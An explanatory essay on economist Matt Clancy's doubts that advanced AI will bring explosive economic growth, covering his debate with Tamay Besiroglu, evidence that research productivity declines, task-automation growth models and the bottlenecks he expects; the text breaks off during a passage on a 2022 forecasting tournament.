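# Matt Clancy's skepticism about AI-driven explosive economic growth

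## Who Matt Clancy is, what he forecasts, and why he thinks research gets harder

Matt Clancy is an economist who studies where new technologies come from, what it takes to find them and how they spread. He expects advanced AI to speed up economic growth, but he doubts that it will make growth ten times faster, which some AI researchers think is more likely than not. His doubt starts from the fact that, for as long as economists have had data, steady technological progress has taken more and more research effort.

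### The forecast

In June 2023 the magazine Asterisk published *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, then a research scientist at MIT and associate director of Epoch, a group that tracks trends in AI. They used Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth, which is annual growth of at least ten times the past century's rate, sustained for at least a decade. Income per person grew by roughly 2 percent a year over the twentieth century, so explosive growth would mean about 20 percent a year or more.

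Besiroglu and Clancy each estimated the chance of explosive growth if someone builds AI that can do most or all of the tasks people do now, including running companies and designing experiments. Besiroglu put it at 65 percent, and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent, "depending on how I'm feeling", with most of that probability near the bottom of the explosive range. Besiroglu thought there was about an 80 percent chance that such AI would be built this century.

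The condition is a little imprecise. In *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, a summary of the debate for his newsletter readers, Clancy described the AI in question as able to do any mental work a person can do, which is roughly what people in the field mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AI that can do the mental work in any job can't necessarily do the whole job, and part of the disagreement is about that difference.

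Explosive growth of 20 percent a year would multiply income by about 6.2 in ten years, a rise that takes about 92 years at 2 percent. Someone earning $50,000 would earn roughly $310,000 after ten years at the faster rate and $61,000 at the slower one. Clancy thinks growth will very likely pick up once AI spreads through the economy, but even if it tripled to 6 percent a year, he would still have been right to bet against an explosion.

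### An agricultural economist who wants faster growth

Clancy came to the subject through research on agriculture. He has a doctorate in economics from Iowa State University and, according to the Institute for Progress's page *Matt Clancy*, earlier degrees from the London School of Economics and Cambridge. Before turning to philanthropy, he taught at Iowa State and did research for the US Department of Agriculture, where science policy was part of his job. His papers from those years cover topics such as animal antibiotics and farm patents. In *The Roots of Agricultural Innovation*, Clancy, Heisey and colleagues (2020) traced the knowledge behind US agricultural patents from 1976 to 2018 and found that more than half of it came from outside agriculture.

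After a period at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Clancy joined the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, in November 2022 as the first head of its innovation policy programme (Coefficient Giving, *Matt Clancy*). In March 2025 the grantmaker launched an Abundance and Growth Fund, which would spend at least $120 million over three years to speed up science and growth and to lower the cost of living (Coefficient Giving, *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund*, 2025). Clancy ran the fund on an interim basis and got the permanent job that May. Although he is sceptical about explosive growth, his job is to raise growth, and he thinks even small increases are very valuable. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, Clancy (2026) estimated that lifting US growth from 2 to 2.1 percent for a single year would yield about $1.2 trillion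 in income and health benefits.

### How a living literature review works

Most of Clancy's evidence comes from New Things Under the Sun, a website and newsletter on the economics of innovation that had more than 18,000 subscribers by May 2025. He calls it a living literature review. In *What is a Living Literature Review?*, Clancy (2024) explained that one expert writes a set of articles that synthesize academic research on a topic in language outsiders can follow, and revises them as new studies appear. Readers should be able to see how the author reached a conclusion, and over the years they can learn how far to trust the author's judgment.

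Clancy makes substantive revisions to his articles. In *December 2022 Updates*, Clancy (2022) added new studies of patents and scientific citations to two older articles, and printed a chart that seemed to contradict one of them before explaining why he thought it misleading. An obvious weakness of the method is that even a careful reader of papers cannot vouch for their data. In late 2024 an economics paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers described a large experiment with AI at a materials science company, and Clancy worked it into three articles. In May 2025 MIT said that the paper should be withdrawn from public discussion, and two of its economists said they had no confidence in the data. In *May 2025 Updates*, Clancy (2025) removed the paper, apologised for having promoted it, and admitted that two of the articles now contained nothing about modern AI tools. He chose not to tighten his standards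 because he sees the project as trading some reliability for speed and plain speaking.

A review of this kind can show that many imperfect studies tend toward the same conclusion. It can't settle what happens in an economy with AGI, because no one has studied one. Clancy draws on the review for a historical pattern that he brings to the growth debate, and the case for that pattern is strong.

### The evidence that ideas get harder to find

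Clancy has written two articles for the site on the claim that discovery gets harder, one about technology and one about science, and a review of the same evidence for the OECD. All three start from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020), which compared the speed of progress in several fields with the research effort behind it. Research productivity is progress divided by effort. The paper measures effort as research spending divided by a scientist's wage, which is the number of scientists the money could hire. An industry that spends $20 million when a scientist costs $20,000 has 1,000 "effective researchers", and it still has 1,000 if both figures quadruple.

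Computer chips are the clearest example of research getting harder. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century. According to NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping up this pace took around 18 times as much research as in 1971, so research productivity fell 6.8 percent a year.

Crops are also a good test because an ear of corn is much the same product as it was fifty years ago, so there is little doubt about what has improved. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat have risen by about 1.5 percent a year since 1960. Yield growth did not speed up even though, as Clancy reports in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, research effort on corn and soybeans grew more than twentyfold counting only work on better plants, and sixfold counting pesticides and fertilisers as well.

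The medical results are less consistent. Bloom and colleagues counted the years of life saved per clinical trial or journal article on a disease. In some periods before 1990, constant effort brought constant or even rising gains. Over the long run, though, research productivity against cancer and heart disease fell at close to the 5 percent a year they found for seed yields. For new drugs, Wladawsky-Berger (2018) reports their finding that research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014 and research productivity fell fivefold.

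Case studies can be picked to suit a thesis, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at US companies with public accounts, using measures such as sales growth as a stand-in for innovation. Research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of the sample. Sales growth is a crude measure, since a company can grow by entering a new market without inventing anything. For the United States as a whole, they used total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. On that measure, research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort in that time to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

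Another of Clancy's examples comes from his opponent, Besiroglu, whose 2020 master's thesis compared progress on machine-learning benchmarks with the number of people publishing in the field. In computer vision, research effort grew about tenfold while the rate of improvement stayed flat. Clancy uses "mostly" in his title because there are exceptions in other fields. Wheat and cotton yields kept growing for long periods with no increase in research, and in German information services research productivity was higher in 2006–2015 than in the decade before.

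US patents per effective researcher have risen in recent years, which seems to contradict Clancy's view that research is getting harder. In response, he cites the economist Aakash Kalyani, who searched patent texts for technical phrases that had not appeared in the previous five years and labelled as "creative" the roughly 15 percent of patents that were unusually rich in them. Creative patents per head of population have fallen since at least 1990. A filter that reverses a result deserves some suspicion, but Kalyani tested this one and found that creative patents are associated with new products and higher productivity, while other patents generally are not.

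The evidence is more indirect for science than for technology. Scientists publish about as many papers per head as they did a century ago, or slightly more, so in *Science is getting harder* Clancy looks for signs that the typical discovery has become smaller. Until the 1970s, about 90 percent of the papers behind science Nobel Prizes were less than twenty years old at the time of the award; by 2015 the figure was close to 50 percent. In larger fields, a new paper is less likely ever to join the most-cited 0.1 percent. Patents also cite recent science less than they used to.

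Clancy concedes that each of these measures has holes, but argues that "they are not the same holes". That is only partly true of the science evidence, because several of the measures depend on what scientists cite. An ageing workforce that keeps citing the papers it read early in its career would push all of those measures in the same direction, as Clancy himself mentions. The technology evidence does not have that problem, and it provides most of the support for his argument.

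### Are they measuring the right thing?

The usual criticism of Bloom and colleagues is that they measured only one of the many aims of research. Besides raising yields, crop scientists breed plants to survive drought or resist pests, and chip designers work on energy use as well as transistor counts. If a growing share of research goes to these other aims, research could be as productive as ever without the gains appearing in yields or transistor counts.

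Clancy accepts the point and asks how large the shift would have to be. Research on corn has grown by a factor of six to twenty, so for its productivity to have stayed constant, the share of research that raises yields would have to have fallen by 83 to 95 percent. For chips, the share aimed at fitting in more transistors would have to have fallen from 100 percent in 1970 to about 5 percent in 2015. Some shift of this kind has surely happened, but one that large is hard to believe.

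A deeper dispute is over what counts as steady progress. In his OECD review *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy gives the example of US corn between 1980 and 2008, when agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a fairly constant 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Measured in bushels, research stayed equally productive, but percentage growth slowed from 1.5 to 1.0 percent a year because the same gain was added to a larger harvest. Critics ask why a fixed number of researchers should be expected to produce a fixed percentage gain. Clancy replies that researchers' tools improve along with the economy, so in some standard growth models a fixed number of effective researchers would do so. He also notes that people are used to percentages. The percentage measure is the relevant one for explosive growth, which is itself stated as a percentage, such as 20 percent a year.

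Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel object that the big gains come from new kinds of technology, as when people built cars instead of breeding faster horses. That would keep research productivity from falling if each new field made up for diminishing returns in the last. But medicine has developed antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy, and gaining a year of life still takes more research than it used to.

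Clancy leaves open whether research gets harder because of nature or because of the institutions that fund and organise science. The explanation he finds most natural is the "burden of knowledge", an idea from the economist Benjamin Jones. Making a discovery usually requires mastering earlier ones, and there are more of those every year. Researchers respond by studying longer, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Jones (2005) modelled this idea and found that data on individual inventors matched all six of the model's predictions. The ages of Nobel laureates also fit this explanation. According to Scientific American's *Age for Nobel-Winning Work Rises*, Jones and Bruce Weinberg studied 525 science laureates and found that about two-thirds of the few who won before 1905 had done their main work before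 the age of 40, whereas by 2000 most had done it later. A shift from theory towards experiment accounts for part of the change.

The burden of knowledge can sometimes shrink. The essay *Against the Burden of Knowledge* gives the example of astronomy, where people who adopted the Copernican system no longer had to master Ptolemy's. Jones's idea still holds as long as new theories add more to what researchers must learn than they remove, which his data on inventors suggest. Each human researcher has to spend years learning the field and then retires, whereas a developer can train an AI model once and run many copies. The past decline in research productivity may therefore be a poor guide to what AI researchers would face to the extent that it comes from the time people need to reach the frontier, but it applies fully to the extent that the easy discoveries are gone.

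### Why harder ideas cut both ways

Economists have a theory built around this pattern, semi-endogenous growth theory. Lasting growth in income comes from new ideas, because any number of people can use an idea at once without wearing it out. Ideas come from researchers. And each further step of progress takes more research than the one before. The rate of progress is then simply

rate of progress = research effort × research productivity

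and if the second term falls by about 5 percent a year, as it has in the United States, the first must rise by about 5 percent a year to compensate. Countries have managed this by training more scientists and spending more on them. They cannot do it forever with people alone, since the share of the population in research has a ceiling, and after that research can grow only as fast as the population does. Growth may already be feeling the strain. The Abundance and Growth Fund's *28 Thoughts on Abundance and Growth* puts income growth at about 1 percent a year over much of this century, half the earlier rate, though economists have other explanations for the slowdown, such as the shift of spending towards services.

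Ten years of growth at 20 percent would expand the economy as much as 92 years at the usual 2 percent. Research productivity would halve about seven times along the way, so by the end each further percent of growth would take about 135 times as much research as it does today. The economy would also be growing ten times as fast, so research effort would have to reach well over a thousand times its present level within the decade. Human researchers could not supply that increase, since their effective numbers have to double every 13 years just to keep growth at 2 percent. This rough calculation assumes that ideas drive all growth and that each further percent of growth keeps making new ideas harder to find at the same rate.

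With AI researchers it might not be, and in that case the theory supports Besiroglu rather than Clancy. Besiroglu argues that doubling the workers and machines in an economy should double its output even if nobody learns anything new. But some of the extra workers do research, and everyone can use what they discover, so output more than doubles. For most of history a richer economy could feed more people, who had more ideas, and growth accelerated. That loop stalled in the twentieth century because human populations can grow by only a few percent a year. Electricity and computers did not restart it because neither could fully replace a person. AI that could do so would be a workforce that grows as fast as investors can pay for chips. A richer economy would buy more AI researchers, who would find more ideas and make it richer still. The loop would slow as ideas got harder to find, but it would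 not necessarily stop. In the debate, Besiroglu used the same thousandfold increase in research effort to illustrate what advanced AI might supply.

Clancy called this a fair account of the models, and it is one reason he does not put the odds of explosive growth at zero. But he questions the step from AI that does much of the research to AI that does all of it, because as long as some necessary tasks still require people, those tasks can limit how fast the rest proceeds.

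## Why automating part of research may not make growth explode

Clancy's argument about partial automation comes from a 2019 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. They treat invention as a long list of tasks, such as developing theories, running experiments and working out how to manufacture the result. They then ask what happens to growth as machines take over more of them.

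### The task model

In his debate with Besiroglu, Clancy described a simple version of the model. It assumes that inventing enough to keep growth at 2 percent a year requires completing every one of an enormous number of tasks. It also assumes that each task takes 1 percent more hours every year, because research gets harder.

Suppose machines take over half the research tasks and finish them instantly. If the people who did those tasks don't move to the remaining ones, technology advances no faster than before, because those still take as long as ever. If they retrain, each remaining task has twice as many people and takes half the time, so technology advances twice as fast. But this gain happens only once, and if automation then stopped and the hours needed for each task kept growing by 1 percent a year, it would be gone in about 70 years.

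Now suppose machines take over 1 percent of the tasks every year. The people they replace move to the remaining tasks, so each task gets about 1 percent more workers, just enough to cover the extra hours. Growth stays at 2 percent. Clancy thinks this is roughly what happened in the twentieth century, when machines took over a lot of human work and growth did not accelerate.

In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy gives a longer example in which progress comes in steps. Each step multiplies the energy a civilisation can use by ten and takes twice as much inventing as the one before. If people do all the inventing and their number grows by 0.7 percent a year, each step takes a century. If machines also take on 2.3 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the number of people available for each remaining task grows by 3 percent a year, and each step takes 23 years. After a century,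 people do only a tenth of the original tasks, but a step still takes 23 years.

Progress accelerates once machines do all the research. Each step then makes the economy rich enough to build ten times as many robot inventors, while the next step is only twice as hard, so it takes a fifth of the time. If one step takes a century, the next takes 20 years, the one after that takes 4 years, and the one after that takes less than a year.

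In this model, growth can explode in two ways. Machines can take over tasks much faster than they have in the past, or they can take over every task. Automating most tasks does not by itself make growth explode.

A rough calculation with the model suggests that machines would have to do 90 percent of today's research tasks for technology to advance ten times as fast with the same number of researchers, because each remaining task would need ten times as many people. Faster progress also makes research harder sooner. If the effort needed rises by 1 percent a year at today's pace of progress, Clancy's illustrative figure, then after ten years of growth at 20 percent each task would take about 2.7 times as many hours, and machines would have to do 96 percent of the tasks. If the effort rises by 5 percent a year at today's pace, as the US evidence suggests, machines would have to do over 99.9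 percent.

These results depend on the assumption that more of one task cannot make up for less of another. Clancy's example is a field in which machines can analyse data but only people can run experiments. If researchers could make as many discoveries with far fewer experiments and far more analysis, automating the analysis would have much the same effect as automating everything. He believes that a large share of research tasks are bottlenecks, and he suspects that the last few percent of tasks will prove harder to automate and more important than people expect.

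### Besiroglu's reply

Besiroglu accepts that bottlenecks exist but thinks Clancy overstates how much they limit growth. If AI could do 75 percent of the tasks in the economy, he argues, it might take ten times as many digital workers to match the effect of doubling every human input. That is inefficient, but investors can add digital workers by buying more chips. He estimates that automating 75 percent of tasks could raise output ten to a hundred times once people have moved to the remaining work.

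A simple example can test this estimate. Economists measure how easily more of one input makes up for less of another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. At zero, it can't make up for it at all. Below one, every task remains essential, though a surplus in some tasks partly makes up for a shortage in others. Suppose machines do a share *b* of all tasks in unlimited quantity, and everyone moves to the rest. If the elasticity is σ, output rises to

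(1 / (1 − *b*))^(1 / (1 − σ))

times its starting level. With *b* at 75 percent, there are four times as many people on each remaining task, which alone makes output four times as large. At an elasticity of 0.5, the abundance of machine work multiplies it by four again, to sixteen. The table turns these totals into yearly growth, depending on how long the change takes.

| Elasticity | Total rise in output | Yearly growth over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 100 years |
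|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 times | 15% | 7% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 7 times | 22% | 10% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 16 times | 32% | 15% | 2.8% |

This is only an illustration. It favours Clancy by leaving out the extra research that a richer economy would pay for, and it favours Besiroglu by assuming unlimited machine output and no difficulty retraining people. Still, at an elasticity of 0.5 it supports the lower end of Besiroglu's range. A tenfold rise needs an elasticity of about 0.4, and a hundredfold rise needs about 0.7.

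The table also shows that the speed of automation matters at least as much as the elasticity. The same sixteenfold rise is explosive over ten years but barely noticeable over a hundred. Besiroglu argues that for Clancy to be right, there must be many tasks that AI cannot do, or the change must take something like a century. He expects computing power to be sufficient for 90 percent of tasks within a few decades of being sufficient for the first 20 percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, going from 20 to 90 percent would multiply output by 64. Output would grow 23 percent a year if that took twenty years, but 15 percent if it took thirty, which falls short of Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth.

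He adds that stubborn bottlenecks may only delay explosive growth. While the tasks that still need people slow the whole process, machines keep improving at everything else, so automating the last tasks would release all the accumulated productivity gains at once. Investors would also have a strong incentive to automate these bottlenecks because doing so would be very profitable.

### Two readings of the same history

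Clancy answers that all of this was already true in the past. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and people who did calculations by hand. Companies could build as many of those machines as they liked, and the displaced workers found other jobs. Rising wages made it more and more profitable to automate the remaining work, and spending on research rose, but growth stayed at about 2 percent.

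Besiroglu replies that each earlier machine took over a small piece of production, and that using it often meant reorganising everything around it. Engineers also had to design every new machine. An AI that can do whatever a person can do could take over many tasks at once and fit into existing workplaces, and developers can improve it largely by adding computing power.

They disagree about computing power in the same way. Besiroglu says the computation used to train AI systems rose about 100-million-fold in a decade (doubling every six months, a rate he also mentions, would make it about a millionfold), and he takes this as a sign of how quickly automation could proceed. Clancy points out that economic growth did not speed up during that decade. Income data also support Clancy's view. Computers have become vastly more powerful, yet the share of US business income their owners earn from them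 has fallen to 3 percent, after rising from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s. One would expect such a fall if computing cannot easily replace the other things an economy needs.

History is evidence against the idea that cheap, plentiful machines are enough to make growth accelerate, but we can learn much less from it about the effects of fast automation, which has never happened.

### How fast automation has been

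In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones, of the task model, and Tonetti tried to measure how fast machines have taken over tasks. They had ChatGPT list tasks that each industry has needed for decades, such as fitting tyres or managing a car factory, and estimate how automated each one was at different dates. For US private business as a whole, the share of tasks done by machines rose from a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, close to the 2.3 percent Clancy had picked for his example.

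Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with official data on output, wages and capital. They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. Automation raises productivity growth because it moves work from people to machines, which improve faster. If machines had kept improving since 1950 but had taken on no new tasks, productivity growth in US business would have been at least 87 percent lower.

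Jones and Tonetti's finding that most past growth depended on automation rests heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of things like how automated farming was in 1957. This is a shaky way to get data, and in the January 2026 draft they called it the key "weak link" in their results. When they halve the automation rate as a check in the March draft, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

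### Slow growth, or a slow explosion

The second half of the paper forecasts growth using a model in which automation produces more ideas, and ideas make machines better, which leads to more automation. Bottlenecks slow this loop. In January, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 and found that income per person would be only 4 percent higher in 2040 than if growth had stayed constant, and 19 percent higher in 2060. If AI also gave research productivity a one-off 25 percent boost, the gain after twenty years would be 22 percent instead of 4.

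In March they lowered the elasticity to 0.3 and split the forecast into two scenarios. If automation continues as it has in the past, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. But if machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 in this second scenario, unless some essential tasks always require people. No real economy can have infinite income, but growth would pass 20 percent a year on the way there. In May, Jones (2026) raised this scenario's growth rate for 2040 to 13 percent in the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

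Even the slow scenario is less comforting for a sceptic than it looks. Its long-run growth rate is

Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

where Φ measures the strength of the loop between ideas, machines and output. With Φ at 0.95 and population growing by 1 percent a year, the economy is heading for growth of 19 percent a year, although it takes far more than a century to get there. If Φ were 0.9, the figure would be 9 percent, and if it were above 1, growth would accelerate without limit. Nobody can measure Φ that precisely. The model gives some support to Clancy's doubts about the next few decades, but very little to a claim that growth can never explode.

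Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if AI suddenly became infinitely good at certain tasks. Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy. Unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. Unlimited AI for all the work people can do remotely on a computer, about a third of the economy, would raise output by 18 percent at an elasticity of 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that in the journal version of Jones's argument, replacing half of all inputs would raise output by 19 percent, which implies an elasticity of about 0.2.

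Those gains look tiny compared with the ones in the table above, partly because they cover a smaller part of the economy. They are also calculated as if nobody changes jobs, so the people AI replaces add nothing to the remaining tasks, as in Clancy's case without retraining. That assumption is reasonable for the first months after a shock but poor for the following twenty years.

### What the critics say is missing

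Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in the January model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines generally, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. It also assumes that finding ideas will work as it did over the past several decades, though AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. Coey suggests adding "digital workers" as a third kind of input, alongside machines and people.

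The point about bottlenecks seems the strongest. Jones and Tonetti fix in advance the relative difficulty of automating each task, so the last tasks stay hard however much anyone would pay to automate them. Adding digital workers would change less than it appears to, because the model already lets machines replace people completely at any given task. The effect would depend on whether digital workers could do tasks that machines can't do yet, which is again a question about the speed of automation. The scenario based on the computer industry, which came after Coey's post, allows for faster automation but still doesn't let research target particular tasks.

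The blogger Bayesian Investor expects physical work to be automated much sooner than Jones does. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that robots will be able to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040. On that view the elasticity hardly matters, because things like energy will soon replace human labour as the bottleneck. The evidence is mostly AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks, plus some promising results on robot dexterity. Extending that trend to wiring a house or caring for someone with dementia is a guess, though Jones's view that people will do such work for decades is not much better supported.

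*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a recent model by other theorists in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks, if automation is fast enough. Fast automation is already the first of Clancy's two routes to explosive growth, so the model doesn't settle his disagreement with Besiroglu, which is still about speed, as it was in the table.

### AI as a guide to what to try

Much of the AI that scientists use helps them guess which ideas are worth testing, rather than replacing them. Clancy calls any tool that helps in this way a prediction technology, and he has reviewed research on these tools as part of a wider interest in how inventors search.

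Clancy starts from the premise that new ideas are combinations of old ones. In *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, he borrows an example from the economist Martin Weitzman. Thomas Edison tried thousands of materials in his light bulb before he found a filament that worked, and the bulb then became a component that other inventors could use. Because each invention can become a component of others, the number of possible combinations grows explosively. A hundred components make 4,950 pairs, two hundred make 19,900, and the number of larger combinations grows far faster. If growth were limited by the supply of possible ideas, it should have exploded long ago. Clancy argues that it hasn't because people can examine only so many combinations, so progress depends on how well they search.

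Prediction technologies therefore matter more than their small share of research tasks suggests, because they address what limits progress. With a good model of materials, Edison might have tested fifty filaments instead of thousands. But these tools can also mislead researchers. In *Prediction Technologies and Innovation*, Clancy draws on work by Johannes Hoelzemann and colleagues on the streetlight effect, named after the man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. If data show that one candidate is fairly good, researchers may all pursue it and never find a better one that nobody has measured.

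It is harder to judge from Clancy's reviews how much modern AI helps, now that he has removed the materials science experiment. Prediction is also limited in his framework, because someone still has to make the filament and see whether it burns out.

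## The bottlenecks Clancy expects, and why the debate has not converged

In the task model, growth explodes only if machines take over tasks much faster than they ever have, or take over all of them. Clancy doubts either will happen soon, because he expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI down in one industry after another. He listed many in his debate with Besiroglu and suspected he was missing others, since the details that matter are hard to see from outside an industry.

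### What could slow AI down

Most jobs involve some physical work, and Clancy doesn't assume that engineers will build robots that can do it. Besiroglu agrees that physical work might lag. Knowledge work would then become cheap while manufactured goods and buildings stayed expensive, and he expects the high prices to draw investors into automating those industries too.

Some industries may run short of a crucial material, such as rare earth metals. Besiroglu proposes three conditions for testing such claims: the material must be vital to the economy, it must have no good substitute even with much better technology, and it must be so scarce that a huge effort couldn't raise the supply about tenfold. He doesn't know whether rare earths meet these conditions, but he finds the argument weak until someone shows that they do. The test is fair for a material that might hold back the whole economy.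 But Clancy makes the smaller claim that shortages will slow some industries, and a shortage could do that even if the material didn't meet all three conditions.

Machines also need data, and many jobs leave no record that a machine could learn from. Clancy thinks an AI with a robot body might have to learn some jobs at the speed of a human apprentice. In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he contrasted this with chess, where a program can play itself millions of times. Nobody has a model of the physical world good enough for that kind of practice. Workers who fear for their jobs might also refuse to share what they know. Besiroglu did not answer this point in the debate. One possible answer is that each job would need only one apprenticeship, since developers can copy what one machine has learned to all the others.

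Many processes take time. Crops have to grow, and researchers testing a treatment have to wait for the disease to progress. Besiroglu thinks a thousand times more research effort could cut these delays a lot. Engineers could launch hundreds of rocket designs at almost the same time, instead of launching one, watching it blow up and trying again a year later. Better-designed experiments would teach researchers more per test. Simulations could replace some tests of cars, rockets and chips, and AI could help predict which drugs are toxic.

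Much of the delay remains in medicine today. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. In September 2026 it announced, in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, that it had begun a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval. Such trials tend to take years, however quickly AI found the drug. The economist Luis Garicano told the writer Yascha Mounk that however many cancer compounds AI invents, they may still need years of clinical trials. Companies can run many trials in parallel, but that doesn't shorten the time patients take to respond to treatment.

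Long delays don't necessarily mean slow growth, though. If AI found a hundred good drugs a year and each took four years to test, patients would get a hundred new drugs a year from the fifth year on. Delays slow growth more when each step depends on the result of the last. An economy growing 20 percent a year doubles every 3.8 years, so if that growth depended on a chain of four-year experiments, each experiment would have to roughly double what the economy can produce.

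People may want a human to do some jobs even if a machine could do them. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that Taylor Swift's fans can stream her songs but still paid a lot to see her in person. People may also insist on human judges and politicians. He used this to answer the argument that bottlenecks only delay an explosion. If the bottlenecks take a long time to clear, people will already be rich by then and may mostly want things that machines can't supply. Growth could then stay moderate because people are content with what they have.

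Besiroglu discusses regulation at greater length than any other bottleneck. In the United States, a carmaker usually has to sell through dealers, a drug company needs clinical trials, and a lawyer or plumber needs a licence. Clancy expects governments to update such rules for a world with AGI, but slowly, through ordinary democratic politics. Besiroglu replies that AI could raise output so much that the incentive to change or evade the rules would be far stronger than it was for nuclear power, which regulation arguably did hold back. He also estimates that the cost of training a given AI model falls by about 60 percent a year, making it about 10,000 times cheaper after ten years, so enforcing a ban would require extraordinary surveillance. He suggests that people could lose political influence as their labour loses value, leaving the owners of AI to shape the rules. Still, he thinks regulation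 might keep growth near its historical rate.

The point about training costs applies to bans on AI itself, but much less to rules on what people may sell, because a hobbyist with a powerful model still needs approval to sell a drug.

Clancy's last kind of bottleneck is competition in which one side's gain is another's loss. Rival advertisers, political parties and companies fighting over patents could all buy more AI and end up roughly where they started. Besiroglu did not address this either.

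Clancy accepts that AI will meet no serious obstacle in some industries, and that progress there may be explosive. But if people don't want much more of what an industry makes, its product will become cheap and the industry will shrink to a small share of GDP. Suppose an industry makes up 10 percent of the economy, AI makes its product a hundred times cheaper, and people then buy twice as much. Measured at the old prices, the economy makes a one-time gain of 10 percent. The industry's share of spending falls to about 0.2 percent, so even very fast progress there would add little to further growth. Besiroglu mentions that farming's share of the economy plummeted in this way after machines took over ploughing and harvesting.

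### Why the replies did not persuade Clancy

Clancy expects bottlenecks to add up, with materials holding back one industry, data another and regulation a third. He doesn't think any single one would prevent explosive growth on its own. He also called many of Besiroglu's replies speculative. Nobody knows how much AI could learn from parallel experiments, or whether the promise of growth would be enough to change regulations. Clancy thinks these unknowns could resolve in a way that allows explosive growth, but that most of the possible outcomes don't lead to it.

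How much the bottlenecks together lower the probability of explosive growth depends on whether the chances of overcoming them are independent. Suppose AI had a 75 percent chance of overcoming each of the seven kinds of bottleneck in time, and explosive growth required overcoming all of them. If the chances were independent, the overall probability would be 13 percent, which is within Clancy's range of 10 to 20 percent. If a single factor, such as how capable the AI is, decided all seven, the probability would be 75 percent. At the end of the debate, Besiroglu said that anything from 25 to 75 percent was a reasonable estimate.

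The bottlenecks are probably linked to some extent, and Clancy noticed that this could weaken Besiroglu's argument about regulation, which assumes that AI is already extremely powerful. If a shortage of data or slow experiments make AI less powerful than Besiroglu expects, there will be less pressure to change the rules.

In the 2024 interview, Clancy added a comparison with poorer countries. He imagined a hundred billion digital scientists handing over the blueprints for every technology people would otherwise invent in the next fifty years. Many countries are already in a similar position because they use technology about fifty years behind that of the United States. They can borrow money abroad and buy advanced chips from factories that already exist. Yet most don't catch up quickly, and even the best performers, in East Asia, grew by about 10 percent a year. Countries that have grown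 by 20 percent were nearly always small and had found natural resources.

This is good evidence that knowing how to make something is not enough. But it also shows that growth can be very fast despite frictions. Ten years of growth at 10 percent is equivalent to 48 years at 2 percent.

Besiroglu points out that growth sped up enormously after people took up farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, so another acceleration would not be strange. Clancy replied in the interview that the Industrial Revolution is a weaker precedent than it looks. In estimates for 1200 to 1600, growth reached industrial-era rates about a third of the time, and sometimes averaged that much for thirty years before a reversal wiped out the gains. The Industrial Revolution sustained a growth rate that economies had already reached at times, whereas today's economies don't have periods of 20 percent growth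 to sustain.

All this reflects Clancy's distrust of economic models outside the conditions they were built for. Every model leaves things out, and an omission that is harmless at 2 percent growth might be decisive at 20 percent. He agrees with the models' prediction that AI will raise growth, but he doesn't trust their estimates of how much. He connects this with his doubts about AI itself, because if even very clever people can't reliably predict a transformed world from theory and a little data, more intelligence may change less than enthusiasts expect.

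That argument has a gap. An AI wouldn't need to foresee the future to change it, because it could try things and learn from the results, as human inventors do. So the question is again how quickly it could run experiments.

Clancy ended the debate by proposing that they meet again once income per person had tripled. That would take about 55 years at 2 percent annual growth, or about six years at 20 percent.

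### Why neither side has moved

Three years later the two camps were still far apart. Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* reports that Besiroglu, by then head of the company Mechanize, spoke about the same divide at Stanford in October 2025. Clancy tried to explain it in August 2026 in Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* The author describes himself as a sceptic who took part in the magazine's 2023 dialogue, which identifies him as Clancy. He cites a chart by the economist Tom Cunningham in which nearly all economists expect AI's effect on growth to be below 3 percent a year, while people in the AI industry expect far more, in some cases 30 percent.

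His main evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts across many subjects) and specialists in AI and other risks. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any single year before 2100. To encourage participants to argue well and listen, the organisers had each group read the other's arguments and rewarded people for correctly predicting the other group's forecasts.

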